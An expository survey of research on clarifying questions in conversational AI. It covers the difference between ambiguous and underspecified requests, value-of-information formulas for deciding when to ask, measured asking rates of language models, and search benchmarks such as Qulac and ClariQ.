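# Clarifying Questions in Conversational AI and What Their Benchmarks Measure

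## What a clarifying question is and how it is tested

A clarifying question is one that a system asks its user, before or during a task, about what the user wants. People tend to type short requests, which leave details unspecified. The system can ask about those details, or it can guess and proceed. Researchers in conversational AI study which choice serves the user better. They also build benchmarks, which are standard tests that can be run on many models, to measure how well a model chooses between asking and guessing and how good its questions are.

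Suppose a user types "plan my free Saturday" to an assistant that runs on a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The assistant could immediately suggest a drive to the coast, lunch in a harbour restaurant and a long walk, with a return home by dark, or it could ask a question first. Whether a question would help, and which one, depends on what the request leaves unspecified.

### Three gaps in one request

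The user may know they have no car but not think to mention it, which makes the suggested drive to the coast useless to them. One question would have prevented that suggestion. The word "free" could describe a Saturday without appointments or one that costs nothing, and the harbour restaurant suits only the first meaning. The user means one of the two and doesn't realize the word is ambiguous. They have also worked through the last three weekends and never considered whether they want to exert themselves on this one or lie on the grass, so no question can elicit that preference because they haven't formed it yet.

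Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, made similar distinctions after reviewing 198 papers on interactive AI systems. They call a detail *underexpressed* when the user has a specific answer in mind and has not conveyed it, which covers both the car and the word "free". A detail is *indeterminate* when the user cares about it but will settle it only after seeing some alternatives. If two cafés stand on the same square and the user would be happy in either, the request is *underconstrained* on that point, and the assistant can pick one without asking. Ram and colleagues point out that a follow-up question can look much the same whichever kind of gap it addresses. An assistant that asks "quiet or lively?" may be collecting a preference the user already has or prompting the user to form one.

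Researchers use two terms for requests like this, though not consistently. An *ambiguous request* has two or more distinct readings, while an *underspecified request* leaves out details needed for a good result. In *LHAW*, a set of agent tasks with details removed, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by what a model can do without asking. A model can give a complete answer to one reading of an ambiguous request, but an underspecified request, in their strict sense, can't be solved without the missing information. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study only underspecification. Under their formal test, a problem is underspecified if the known facts allow more than one answer.

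In "Plan my free Saturday", the word "free" is ambiguous, and the request is underspecified in nearly every other respect. The two categories overlap, though. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) lists "Who was the president?" as an ambiguous question, but it could equally be called underspecified because it leaves out the year. Both terms describe the request rather than the user. A request that doesn't mention pace is underspecified about pace whether or not the user has a firm preference.

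### Discovered and constructed answers

A *discovered answer* reports something the user already wanted or knew before the question. For example, if a user answers "No" to "Do you have a car?", the user would have no car however the assistant worded the question.

A *constructed answer* is one that the user formed in response to the question and might have formed differently if asked another question. Suppose the assistant asks, "A hike or an exhibition?" The user had thought of neither and picks the exhibition. Had the assistant asked, "Hills or a lake?", the same user might have spent the day swimming and been just as content. Psychologists have studied for decades how people construct preferences while being asked about them. An answer can also be only partly constructed. If the user replies, "The exhibition, I want somewhere quiet", they may have wanted quiet all week but thought of the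 exhibition only when the assistant mentioned it.

It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a user has discovered a preference they already had or formed a new one. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants a personal essay with "a unique tone" but can't say what type when the assistant asks. One draft feels too intimate and the next too distant, and only after several more turns does the user realise that they want something emotionally restrained but still personally revealing. Kim and colleagues write that before an intent has formed, "there is nothing to surface". The user may have always had this taste, or may have acquired it from the drafts. Kim and colleagues' own model of users assumes the first, so the assistant can only bring out preferences the user already leans toward. They grant that real users may start with no direction at all and construct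 what they want entirely in the conversation.

Nobody seems to have a good count of how often users leave out something they already have in mind and how often they think of it only later. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches for sources and writes a long report with citations. They compared 203 opening queries with the versions the researchers ended up with after reading an answer. In 176 cases, the final query contained information that the opening one lacked. Of these, 45% had gained a limit of scope such as a period or a population, 37% a precise technical term, and 33% a preference about the answer, and some had gained more than one. We can't tell from the logs how much of this the researchers had in mind from the start. Someone who adds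 "in children under five" after reading a report may have meant it all along, or may have got the idea from the report.

There is more direct evidence that people have preferences they cannot yet state. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent and asked each about ten features, such as neckline and material. Participants could answer straight away or first request examples or an explanation. All 25 asked for help at least once, though the offer of help may have prompted some of the requests.

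### The four parts of a benchmark

Testing every new model with real people would be slow and expensive, so most benchmarks simulate the user. A typical benchmark consists of a task, a hidden intent, a simulated user and a score.

Builders usually start with the complete version of the task. For the Saturday they might write, "I have no appointments this Saturday. Plan the day for me. I have no car and forty euros, I'd like to see some modern art, and I must be home by six." This full description of what the user wants is called the *hidden intent*, and it is stored in the benchmark. The builders then remove four details (the car, the money, the art and the time) and rewrite the rest as something a person might type, "plan my free Saturday". The tested model is given only this short version of the task.

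The simulated user is a program, usually a second language model, that is given the full description and answers in the person's place. If the tested model asks "How will you get around?", the simulated user replies "By public transport, I don't have a car". It doesn't add that six o'clock is the limit, because the test would be pointless if it volunteered everything. When the questions stop, the tested model writes its plan, and the benchmark scores the plan, or the questions, against a stored target called the *answer key*. Depending on the benchmark, the answer key may be a list of details, a set of documents, a product in a catalogue or a suite of software tests.

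M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, follow this recipe closely, with pictures in place of Saturdays. They take a very detailed image caption and have a language model split it into single details, each with a weight for its importance and a yes-or-no check such as "Is the car red?". They hide some of the details and turn the others into a short request. The assistant questions a simulated user and then writes the description from which an image generator will work. A further model, the judge, runs the checks for the hidden details on that description. The score is the weighted share of hidden details that the assistant got back:

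$$u_{\text{rec}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in H} w_i\, c_i}{\sum_{i \in H} w_i}$$

Here $H$ is the set of hidden details, $w_i$ is the weight of detail $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the final description passes the check for that detail and 0 if it fails. If the car and the six o'clock limit each have a weight of 1 and the budget and the art each have a weight of 0.5, a plan that respects everything except the budget scores 2.5 out of 3, or 0.83. With equal weights it would score 0.75. M R and colleagues report the equal-weight version because it is simpler and the choice never changed the ranking in their evaluations.

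Other benchmarks score only the finished work, so an assistant can do well by luck. In the Saturday example, an assistant that asks nothing and happens to propose a cheap gallery next to a tram stop would score very well. Huang and colleagues report that on MediQ, a medical benchmark, a mid-sized model got roughly 60 to 70% of cases right from the incomplete opening information alone. Their own test therefore separately records whether the facts the model gathered were enough to determine the answer, regardless of the answer it gave.

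Builders also have to decide how the simulated user responds to a question that the stored description doesn't answer. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), the simulated user looks for the answer in a stored profile, and if the profile has none, the benchmark records "No Preference". Pu and colleagues' simulated user tells the agent to use its best judgment. So an assistant that asks the Saturday user "Hills or a lake?" learns nothing, because the description mentions neither, even though a real person might have chosen the lake.

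These are *fixed-intent benchmarks*, meaning that the builders set the answer key before the conversation starts and nothing in the conversation changes it. Some enforce this when selecting items. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), for example, accepts only gaps with a "single unambiguous resolution". A fixed key is attractive because two laboratories can run the same test a year apart and compare their scores.

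### From search engines to agents that work for hours

The first of these datasets were for search engines, where a query of a few words can stand for several different needs. Qulac (2019) and its successor ClariQ paired such queries with questions that a search system might ask. AmbigQA (2020) turned to question answering and found that more than half of a set of questions people had put to Google had several plausible answers. For example, Su and Cardie note that "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. In both settings, a question or a wrong guess takes only a few seconds of the user's time. Both can be more disruptive with agents, which are AI systems that use tools to do things like edit files, run programs and send messages. Pu and colleagues consider tasks of dozens to hundreds of successive actions, where each question interrupts a person who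 has turned to something else and delays the work until they reply. Too many questions also wear down the user's trust, but a silent wrong assumption early on can spoil everything after it. By February 2026, some systems of several agents were running for hours on their own, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

On their own, models have mostly guessed rather than asked. Su and Cardie tested ten models, none newer than GPT-4.1, and found that many could recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it. When simply given the question, they typically answered more than 95% of the time, and even the models most inclined to ask did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Those models are old now, but Wen and colleagues saw much the same in October 2026 with three research agents, one running on GPT-5.4. Most often the agent gave no sign of having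 noticed the gap in the request, and when it did notice, it usually stated an assumption and carried on. If the agent guessed wrong, the user finds out at the end of a long report, has to work out what went wrong, and pays for a second run.

A question at the start might prevent this, and companies now build tools for asking into their products. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, calls such a tool when a task has several valid approaches. Each call contains one to four questions with two to four options each, and work stops until the user replies. According to Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026), users had taken longer than necessary to answer questions in plain text, and the company tried two other designs before it settled on a separate tool. GitHub (2026) gave its Copilot command-line agent a similar tool, and Google announced another in *Plan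 mode is now available in Gemini CLI*. The agent in Cursor's code editor can keep reading and editing files while it waits for an answer. Research assistants also ask questions. According to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, users may be asked about their goals before the research begins.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't agree on how much asking is good. The sample instructions in OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide*, written for its coding agent, favour reasonable assumptions and include the line "do not end your turn with clarifications unless truly blocked". Anthropic's Claude Code asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons Claude Code stops on its own, vague or incomplete requests accounted for 13% of the stops. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, which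 the user may well not have heard of before.

Most benchmarks define what the user wants before the conversation begins, then score how much of it the model recovers. Can such a test account for an answer the user formed only because the model asked?

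## When asking is worth more than guessing

Answering a question takes the user's time, but a wrong guess can leave them with a poor result. In decision theory, an answer is useful only if it could change what the assistant does, and the improvement expected from it is called the *value of information*. The assistant should ask when that value outweighs the time the question takes.

### The calculation

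*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to language-model agents and traces it to work by Raiffa, Schlaifer and Howard in the 1960s. The assistant first lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It then calculates the *expected utility* of each action it could take, which is the average of how good the result would be across those possibilities, weighted by probability. The highest expected utility is how well the assistant can expect to do without asking.

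Next, the assistant goes through the possible answers to a question. Each answer would change the probabilities, and perhaps also which action is best. The assistant therefore finds the best action again for each answer, and averages the results by how likely the answers are. Subtracting the value of acting now and the cost of asking gives the question's net value:

$$\text{net value}(q) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid q)\,\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b_y}[U(\theta,a)] \;-\; \max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b}[U(\theta,a)] \;-\; c$$

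Here $q$ is the question, $y$ is a possible answer, and $p(y \mid q)$ is the probability of getting that answer. $\theta$ is what the user wants, and $U(\theta,a)$ is the utility of action $a$ to a user who wants $\theta$. The assistant's beliefs about $\theta$ are $b$ before the question and $b_y$ after the answer $y$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over those beliefs, $\max_a$ is the maximum over actions, and $c$ is the utility lost by asking. The assistant asks the question with the highest net value, and acts once no question has a net value above zero.

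In the "plan my free Saturday" example, suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 0.6 to "free" meaning a day without appointments and 0.4 to it meaning a day that costs nothing. A plan for the right reading has a utility of 1 and a plan for the wrong one has a utility of 0. The best guess is a plan for a day without appointments, with an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. If the assistant asks which meaning the user intends, it can make the right plan whatever the answer is, so the expected utility is 1. The question is therefore worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and asking is better than guessing if the act of asking reduces utility by less than that.

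The value of asking would be lower if the assistant had a plan that worked under both readings. For example, a picnic and a free concert might have a utility of 0.8 under either one. Acting now would be worth 0.8, and asking first would add only 0.2.

A question has no value if the answer doesn't change the probabilities of what the user might mean, and the user still has to answer it. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives an example in which a user wants a company's "operating loss carryforward" from a table that covers both 2018 and 2019. One model asked for more context, the simulated user only repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. Another model, trained to ask informative questions, asked which period the user meant and then gave the right figure.

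### Irreversible mistakes

So far, a wrong plan has only meant a missed benefit, because the user can throw it away. Suppose instead that the assistant buys non-refundable tickets, and that buying the wrong ones has a utility of −4. Guessing now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−4) = −1, so the assistant would do better to buy nothing, which has a utility of 0. A question that settles the matter is now worth 1 − 0 = 1, so asking would be worthwhile even if it reduced utility by more than twice the old maximum.

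The same change raises the confidence an assistant needs before it can skip the question. Suppose asking lowers utility by 0.1, so that asking and then acting correctly yields 0.9. If a wrong plan has a utility of 0, the assistant should guess only when it is more than 90% sure of its interpretation. With the tickets, where a wrong plan has a utility of −4, it has to be more than 98% sure, since 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−4) = 0.9.

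Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked out thresholds of this kind in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Two of its twelve principles are that a system should consider its uncertainty about the user's goals, and that it should use dialogue to resolve the uncertainties that matter while weighing the risk of bothering people needlessly. Horvitz's example was LookOut, an add-on to the Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

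Opening the calendar, asking, and doing nothing each have one utility if the user wants the service and another if they don't. As an invented example, let those utilities be 1 and 0.4 for opening the calendar, 0.8 and 0.7 for asking, and 0.2 and 1 for doing nothing. LookOut should then do nothing if the probability that the user wants the service is below about 0.33, ask if it is between 0.33 and 0.6, and open the calendar if it is above 0.6. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is absorbed in something else. If that lowers the utility of opening the calendar unwanted from 0.4 to 0, and nothing else changes, the threshold for opening it rises from 0.6 to about 0.78.

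When LookOut couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. This was less helpful than finding the exact day, but it was useful under several readings of the message.

### Ranking questions and measuring uncertainty

Later researchers often kept only part of the calculation. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, wanted to choose the best question to put to someone who had posted a technical problem on a help forum. They scored each question by its *expected value of perfect information*, which they define as a sum over possible answers:

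$$\mathrm{EVPI}(q \mid p) = \sum_{a} P(a \mid p, q)\, U(p + a)$$

Here $p$ is the post and $a$ is an answer, though the symbols had different meanings above, and $U(p+a)$ measures how complete the post would be with that answer added. If someone needs help with settings on the Ubuntu operating system, it makes sense to ask which version they have. The make of their wifi card is unlikely to matter. Asking whether they have one exact version and processor is also a poor question, because a "no" would rule out very little. The sum has no term for acting now or for the burden of asking. These omissions don't affect the ranking if all questions are equally burdensome, but they mean the score can't show whether to ask at all.

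Rao and Daumé collected about 77,000 posts, each with a clarifying question and an answer, and trained a neural network to estimate both parts of the sum. Ten experts then judged ten candidate questions for each of 500 posts, with two experts per post. The network beat the simpler methods in the comparison. The two experts seldom chose the same question as the best one (agreement was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but one expert's favourite was usually acceptable to the other. Most posts had several reasonable questions, so a benchmark that accepts only the question someone originally asked will mark other good questions as wrong.

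Many current methods leave out utility and measure how much an answer would reduce the assistant's uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, which is zero when one possibility is certain and highest when all are equally likely. A question's *expected information gain* is the entropy before the question minus the average entropy after the answer. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) credits this idea to Lindley in 1956. If the two meanings of "free" have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is 0.97 bits, and a question that settles the meaning has an expected information gain of 0.97 bits.

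*BED-LLM* (2025) has a language model propose several multiple-choice questions and asks the one with the highest expected gain. *CLAIM* (2026) groups the model's own answers by meaning, measures the entropy over those groups, and prefers the question that reduces it most. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) train a separate small model to ask questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. They reward it when an exchange raises the probability it assigns to the user's true goal. Across five agents, this raised the success rate by 3.7% on average and added only 0.3 steps per task. When they instead rewarded questions that another language model judged to be good, the average success rate fell below the rate with no questions.

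Information gain doesn't measure how much a mistake would matter. The meaning of "free" carries 0.97 bits whether the assistant is about to write a plan or buy the tickets, and even if the same picnic would be perfect under both readings. The simplest uncertainty method, which is to ask until the model's confidence passes a fixed level, has the same weakness. Dong and colleagues tested this with two guessing games, one about animals and one about medical diagnoses. A right answer was worth 1 for an animal and 10 for a diagnosis, and each question subtracted 0.05. Their agent kept asking about the diagnosis for several rounds after the agent with a fixed confidence level had stopped.

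The full calculation matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worse on the guessing games with Gemini 2.5 Flash when the penalty for asking was high. At a penalty of 0.2 per question, the agent's average score was −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the rule should do at least as well on average as never asking, so the agent probably overestimated the value of its questions. The language model produces those probabilities itself by estimating what the user wants, generating possible answers and estimating again after each one. Dong and colleagues also chose the penalty themselves, and they say that modelling the real effort to the user is an open problem.

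### How often models ask

Su and Cardie compared recognising ambiguity with asking about it on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. The table gives the results for five of their ten models when given no supporting documents.

| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Unambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
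| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |

Su and Cardie suggest that the large gap between the first and last columns arises because training rewards confident answers more than questions. But the middle column makes the recognition look less impressive, because GPT-4.1 also called half of the unambiguous questions ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked most often, did so slightly more on unambiguous questions (5.4%) than on ambiguous ones. Naming the actress in each of the three *Annie* films would also have been a sensible response, since it covers the likely readings without troubling the user, but the test would have counted it as a plain answer.

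Newer models still ask rarely. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) uses a puzzle in which a person describes pieces to a model that has to pick them out of 24 similar ones. When the models saw pictures of the pieces, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5 on 16.7% and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%. With text descriptions instead of pictures, the rates were 1.6%, 23.8% and 8.8%. Many instructions were clear enough, so the ideal rate is well below 100%, but the models mostly went ahead without asking even when they were most uncertain.

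Poelitz and colleagues measured the models' uncertainty by separately having them assign a probability to each piece. As instructions went from very detailed to vague, uncertainty grew from the equivalent of about 4 equally likely pieces to about 16, and the error rate rose from 0% to 77%. Look-alike pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but hardly changed the models' stated uncertainty.

The estimated value of asking depends heavily on which probabilities go into the formula. A model gave the words of its chosen action an average probability of 0.97, but only 53% of the placements were right. If a right placement is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, using 0.97 as the chance of being right would value a perfect question at 0.03 instead of 0.47.

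In other tests, models often miss the ambiguity. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, questions to turn into database queries. Some were ambiguous, such as "List recent courses", which doesn't define "recent". The models judged about half of the ambiguous questions answerable. When they asked for clarification and received a relevant reply, their queries were on average within 3 percentage points of the accuracy they reached when the request stated the intended meaning from the start. So the models could use clarification well, and they lost the most accuracy when they hadn't asked for it.

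More reasoning before answering doesn't seem to make models ask enough questions. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), nearly all models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked fewer questions than the vague programming tasks needed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer still with extended thinking on. Explicitly telling a model to ask has mixed effects. In *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), this instruction helped Claude Opus 4.7 pass more of the intermediate checkpoints, but the model's final accuracy fell slightly.

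A model can also ask many questions and still miss the valuable ones. In November 2026, *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues) tested this on 43 planning tasks, such as delivery routes and staff rotas. A simulated operator knows facts that are missing from the records, and an optimisation program calculates what each fact is worth. For a fact the agent hasn't asked about, the program finds the plan with the smallest worst-case loss, given that the fact may or may not hold. That loss is the fact's value. Unlike the formula above, this calculation needs no probabilities.

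One task involves a candy maker whose records contain wrong ingredient prices. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but leaves the best blend unchanged, so an agent that knows the other facts gains nothing by learning it, whereas the true price of maltose changes the blend and is worth asking about. Many of the valuable facts are paired with a fact that seems just as important but has no value. Three of the four models uncovered 39 to 52% of the valuable facts and 32 to 41% of the paired facts with no value, and GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, asked an average of 8.2 questions per task, and 58% of its first plans were still unworkable. When the agents had all the facts from the start, only 5 to 28% of first plans were unworkable.

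The operator in these tasks answers only questions about specific things. An agent that asks "Any other constraints?" learns nothing, although a real dispatcher would probably mention that a driver has to be back by ten. The exact failure rates therefore depend on how unhelpful this operator is. But the operator's rule doesn't explain why the agents' specific questions were so poorly chosen. On the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions per task and found only 37% of the facts that mattered.

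### Ambiguous to which model?

Most of these tests label a request as ambiguous or clear once and use the same label for every model. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., October 2026) proposes that the label should depend on the model. Its example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", where the answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. The paper defines a question's *world ambiguity* as the number of correct answers it allows, and its *model ambiguity* as the number of those answers a particular model can give. A model that can give both answers should ask which film the user means. One that can give only the 2016 answer should give it, and one that can give neither should say it can't answer.

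One method for estimating what a model knows has the model list possible answers and write a more specific question for each. The model then answers each specific question several times, and an answer counts only if the model gives it consistently. The method was tested on four models, up to GPT-5.5, with trivia and database questions. It recovered the set of known answers better than the alternatives in seven of twelve comparisons. Its advantage was clearest with smaller models. With GPT-5.5, a rival method did better on a carefully checked set of 100 trivia questions.

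The value-of-information formula partly supports this proposal. If the model would answer "Scarlett Johansson" whatever the user replied, the question has no value. But if the user specified the 1967 film, the model could at least respond that it had no answer, which is usually better than a confident wrong one. With web search, it could look up the right name. Tang, Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out readings a model can recognise but not answer. For an agent with a search tool, those readings may be the most worth asking about.

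### What the formula takes for granted

Both expected utilities in the formula use the same function $U$. The user's answer changes the assistant's beliefs from $b$ to $b_y$ but doesn't change what the user wants, $\theta$. Dong and colleagues rely on this assumption when they predict a reply by supposing that the user already wants a particular $\theta$ and estimating what that user would say. Deng and colleagues compare the probability of one stored goal before and after the exchange. M R and colleagues, who use the same formula for image requests, also keep the user's utility fixed while the assistant asks.

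The formula for a question's value assumes that hearing the question doesn't change how the user ranks the possible plans for Saturday. This is reasonable when the answer exists before the question is asked, such as whether the user has a car. It is harder to justify when the user forms the answer in response to the question, as when choosing between a hike and an exhibition.

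## Search and question-answering datasets

In the early search datasets, what the user wants is also treated as fixed. *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (Aliannejadi, Zamani, Crestani and Croft, 2019) introduced Qulac, short for "questions for lack of clarity", which was, as far as its creators knew, the first dataset of clarifying questions for search.

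### Qulac's table of answers

Qulac's search topics come from the web search track of TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems. According to TREC's guidelines (2009), the organisers based the topics on the logs of a commercial search engine. The systems had to search about a billion web pages, and assessors judged whether the pages the systems found were relevant.

Aliannejadi and Crestani call each need behind a query such as "dinosaur" a *facet*. Their 198 topics have 762 facets, nearly four each. In 57 topics the words have more than one meaning, while in the other 141 the subject is clear but people could want different things from it. *Asking Clarifying Questions Based on Negative Feedback in Conversational Search* (Bi, Ai and Croft, 2021) reuses the dataset and gives an example of each kind. "Memory" could mean human memory, computer memory or a board game, whereas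 someone who types "elliptical trainer" might want reviews or a cheap second-hand machine.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the clarifying questions. Each one pretended to be a conversational assistant, looked the topic up on a search engine to see what people might want from it, and wrote six questions. Two experts then removed duplicates and bad questions, and added new ones for facets that needed them. This left 2,639 questions, about 13 per topic.

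Other workers supplied the answers. A worker saw a topic, one of its facets and a single question, and replied as a user who had typed that topic and wanted that facet. The result is a table of 10,277 question-answer pairs, which Aliannejadi and Crestani describe as a function:

$$A(t, f, q) \rightarrow a$$

Here $t$ is the topic, $f$ the facet, $q$ the question and $a$ the answer. During a test, the system picks a question and the benchmark looks up the answer the worker wrote for that topic, facet and question, so nobody has to type a reply. This works only if the system chooses from the stored questions. Aliannejadi and Crestani concede that no bank holds every question a system might ask, but collecting answers to unlimited questions in advance would be impossible.

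In the paper's example, Alice and Robin both type "dinosaur". The system knows nothing about either of them, so it first asks both whether they want dinosaur books. Robin wants books, so the stored answer is positive and the system next asks about a particular type of dinosaur. Alice wants something else. If her facet were pictures, for example, the table might return "No, I want pictures", and the system would try another direction. The worker marks a question "No answer" when the facet description doesn't cover what it asks.

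### Scoring a question by its search results

To score a question, the benchmark adds the question and its answer to the original query, searches again, and checks the results against the chosen facet only. Aliannejadi and Crestani give a hypothetical example in which "dinosaur" has ten relevant pages, six for one facet and four for another. If the first facet is chosen, the other four pages count as misses, even though they would be hits for a user who wanted the second.

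In the paper's main results table, the top page was relevant in 18.4% of cases when the system asked nothing and in 38.2% when it asked the best available question, a gain of 107%. The abstract puts the gain from one good question at over 170%, the introduction at over 100% and the conclusion at over 150%. Part of the discrepancy arises because 173% is the gain on a different measure. In a separate comparison of conversations with only one question, the share of relevant top pages rose from 19.3% to 49.9%, a gain of 158%.

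These figures are upper limits because they use the best question, chosen after seeing the answers and the search results. A neural network choosing without seeing the answer reached 26.6%. The worst question lowered the share to 14.5%, below the result with no question at all. The network's questions improved the results for 45% of facets and made them worse for 19%.

Some of the damage came from the search method rather than the questions. It ranks pages by the words they share with the conversation:

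$$p(w) = \alpha\, p_{\text{query}}(w) + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{dialogue}}(w), \qquad \text{score}(d) = \sum_{w} p(w) \log p(w \mid d)$$

Here $p_{\text{query}}(w)$ is the probability of the word $w$ in the original query, $p_{\text{dialogue}}(w)$ is its probability in the questions and answers, and $\alpha$ sets their relative weight. A page $d$ scores highly if it often uses the words that matter in the conversation.

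Qulac's score partly measures how well a question's wording suits a simple search engine. One user typed "sit and reach test", wanting to know how to do the test properly. The system asked, "Do you want to know how to perform this test?", and the user said yes. The question matched what the user wanted, yet the results got much worse, by as much as if the first relevant page had dropped from first place to fourth. Aliannejadi and Crestani suspect that the exchange shared no useful words with the relevant pages. When another user typed "euclid" and said yes to "Do you want a biography?", the results improved greatly, perhaps because the word "biography" appears on the right pages.

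### One facet per user

Aliannejadi and Crestani treat each facet as a different user's need. For example, Robin wants books and Alice wants something else. No user in the dataset wants both or switches from one to the other.

They also set aside *exploratory search*, in which people look around a subject without a definite target. In their example, a system answers the query "sigir 2019" with the submission deadline and then asks whether the user wants to know where the conference will be held. The user may not have thought about the venue before being asked. They leave such questions to later work and suggest collecting a similar dataset for them.

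When each user has one fixed facet, a conversation can become a guessing game. Bi and colleagues set it up as one, giving the system up to five yes/no questions to find the user's "true intent". Many of Qulac's stored refusals revealed the intent, as in "No. I want to know B", so they shortened these answers to "no". Their best model found the intent within five questions in 59.2% of conversations. Most of those conversations began with a question that Bi and colleagues had chosen because it missed the intent, so the figure reflects the model's ability to recover from a bad first question more than its ability to ask good questions from the start.

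### ClariQ and requests that need no question

Every topic in Qulac has several facets, so the dataset can't show whether a system avoids asking unnecessary questions. ClariQ filled this gap by including topics with only one facet. *ConvAI3* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020) presented it as a public challenge in which research teams competed on the same data. *Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2021) describes the full dataset, in which 48 of the 298 topics have a single facet.

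Annotators turned the keyword queries into conversational requests and rated how much each one needed clarification, from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest). "What is average charitable donation?" got a 1, and "I'm looking for information on worm" got a 4. Two annotators usually agreed (0.78, where 1 is perfect).

The single-facet topics also have questions and answers, which show how firmly the workers kept to their assigned needs. One request was for reviews of *Les Misérables*, and its only facet was reviews of the film. When asked whether they wanted highly rated reviews, the worker said they wanted all reviews of the film, though someone choosing what to watch that evening might well have said yes.

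In the first stage of the challenge, systems predicted the clarification rating and picked a question from a bank, as in Qulac. In the second stage, the best systems talked to people, who rated each response for relevance and naturalness. The organisers illustrated naturalness with a user who asks about Zurich zoo and wants to know how many elephants it has, but doesn't say so. The system asks about opening hours, the user answers only "no", and the system then asks about elephants. The question is relevant, but the conversation is unnatural because a real visitor would probably have mentioned the elephants.

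Aliannejadi and colleagues also tested six of their own methods for choosing a clarifying question, five of which used small language models of the time, such as BERT and RoBERTa. The table compares two of the six with the worst and best possible choices, on topics not used in training.

| Choice of question | First relevant page (MRR) | Top page relevant | Top three pages (nDCG@3) |
|---|---|---|---|
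| Worst question | 0.054 | 0.0% | 0.010 |
| No question | 0.322 | 22.7% | 0.113 |
| RoBERTa | 0.319 | 23.4% | 0.127 |
| BERT with keyword matching | 0.322 | 24.5% | 0.120 |
| Best question | 0.488 | 42.8% | 0.211 |

MRR is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant page, so it is 1 if that page always comes first. None of the six models did better on MRR than asking nothing. Four did slightly better on nDCG@3, the main measure, which rates the first three results. The best question in the bank would have helped far more, so the bank contained good questions that the models mostly failed to find. On the topics that the researchers used during development, all six models had beaten asking nothing on MRR.

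### Questions from Stack Exchange

On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, people ask clarifying questions because they want to help with a real problem. Rao and Daumé collected their 77,000 posts from three of the network's technical forums. The person who wrote the post answered the question in a comment or by editing the post to add the missing detail, and could say anything, with no assigned facet to follow.

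The drawback is that each post has an answer only to the question that someone actually asked, so if a model asks a different question, the dataset has no reply from the original poster. Rao and Daumé used questions and answers from similar posts instead, but these came from other people with other problems. Qulac can supply an answer to any stored question about a topic, but the answer comes from someone playing the searcher.

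About 7% of the questions Rao and Daumé found were suggestions rather than clarifying questions, such as "have you considered installing X?", and they wrote rules to remove them. That makes sense for a dataset about missing information, but such suggestions may give the poster a new idea.

Kumar and Black (2020) aimed to make *ClarQ* a large dataset. They trained a classifier to pick out the clarifying questions from about 6.2 million comments on 173 Stack Exchange sites, and it selected about 2.1 million. On a sample that they labelled by hand, 82% of its selections were correct, but it missed more than half of the real clarifying questions.

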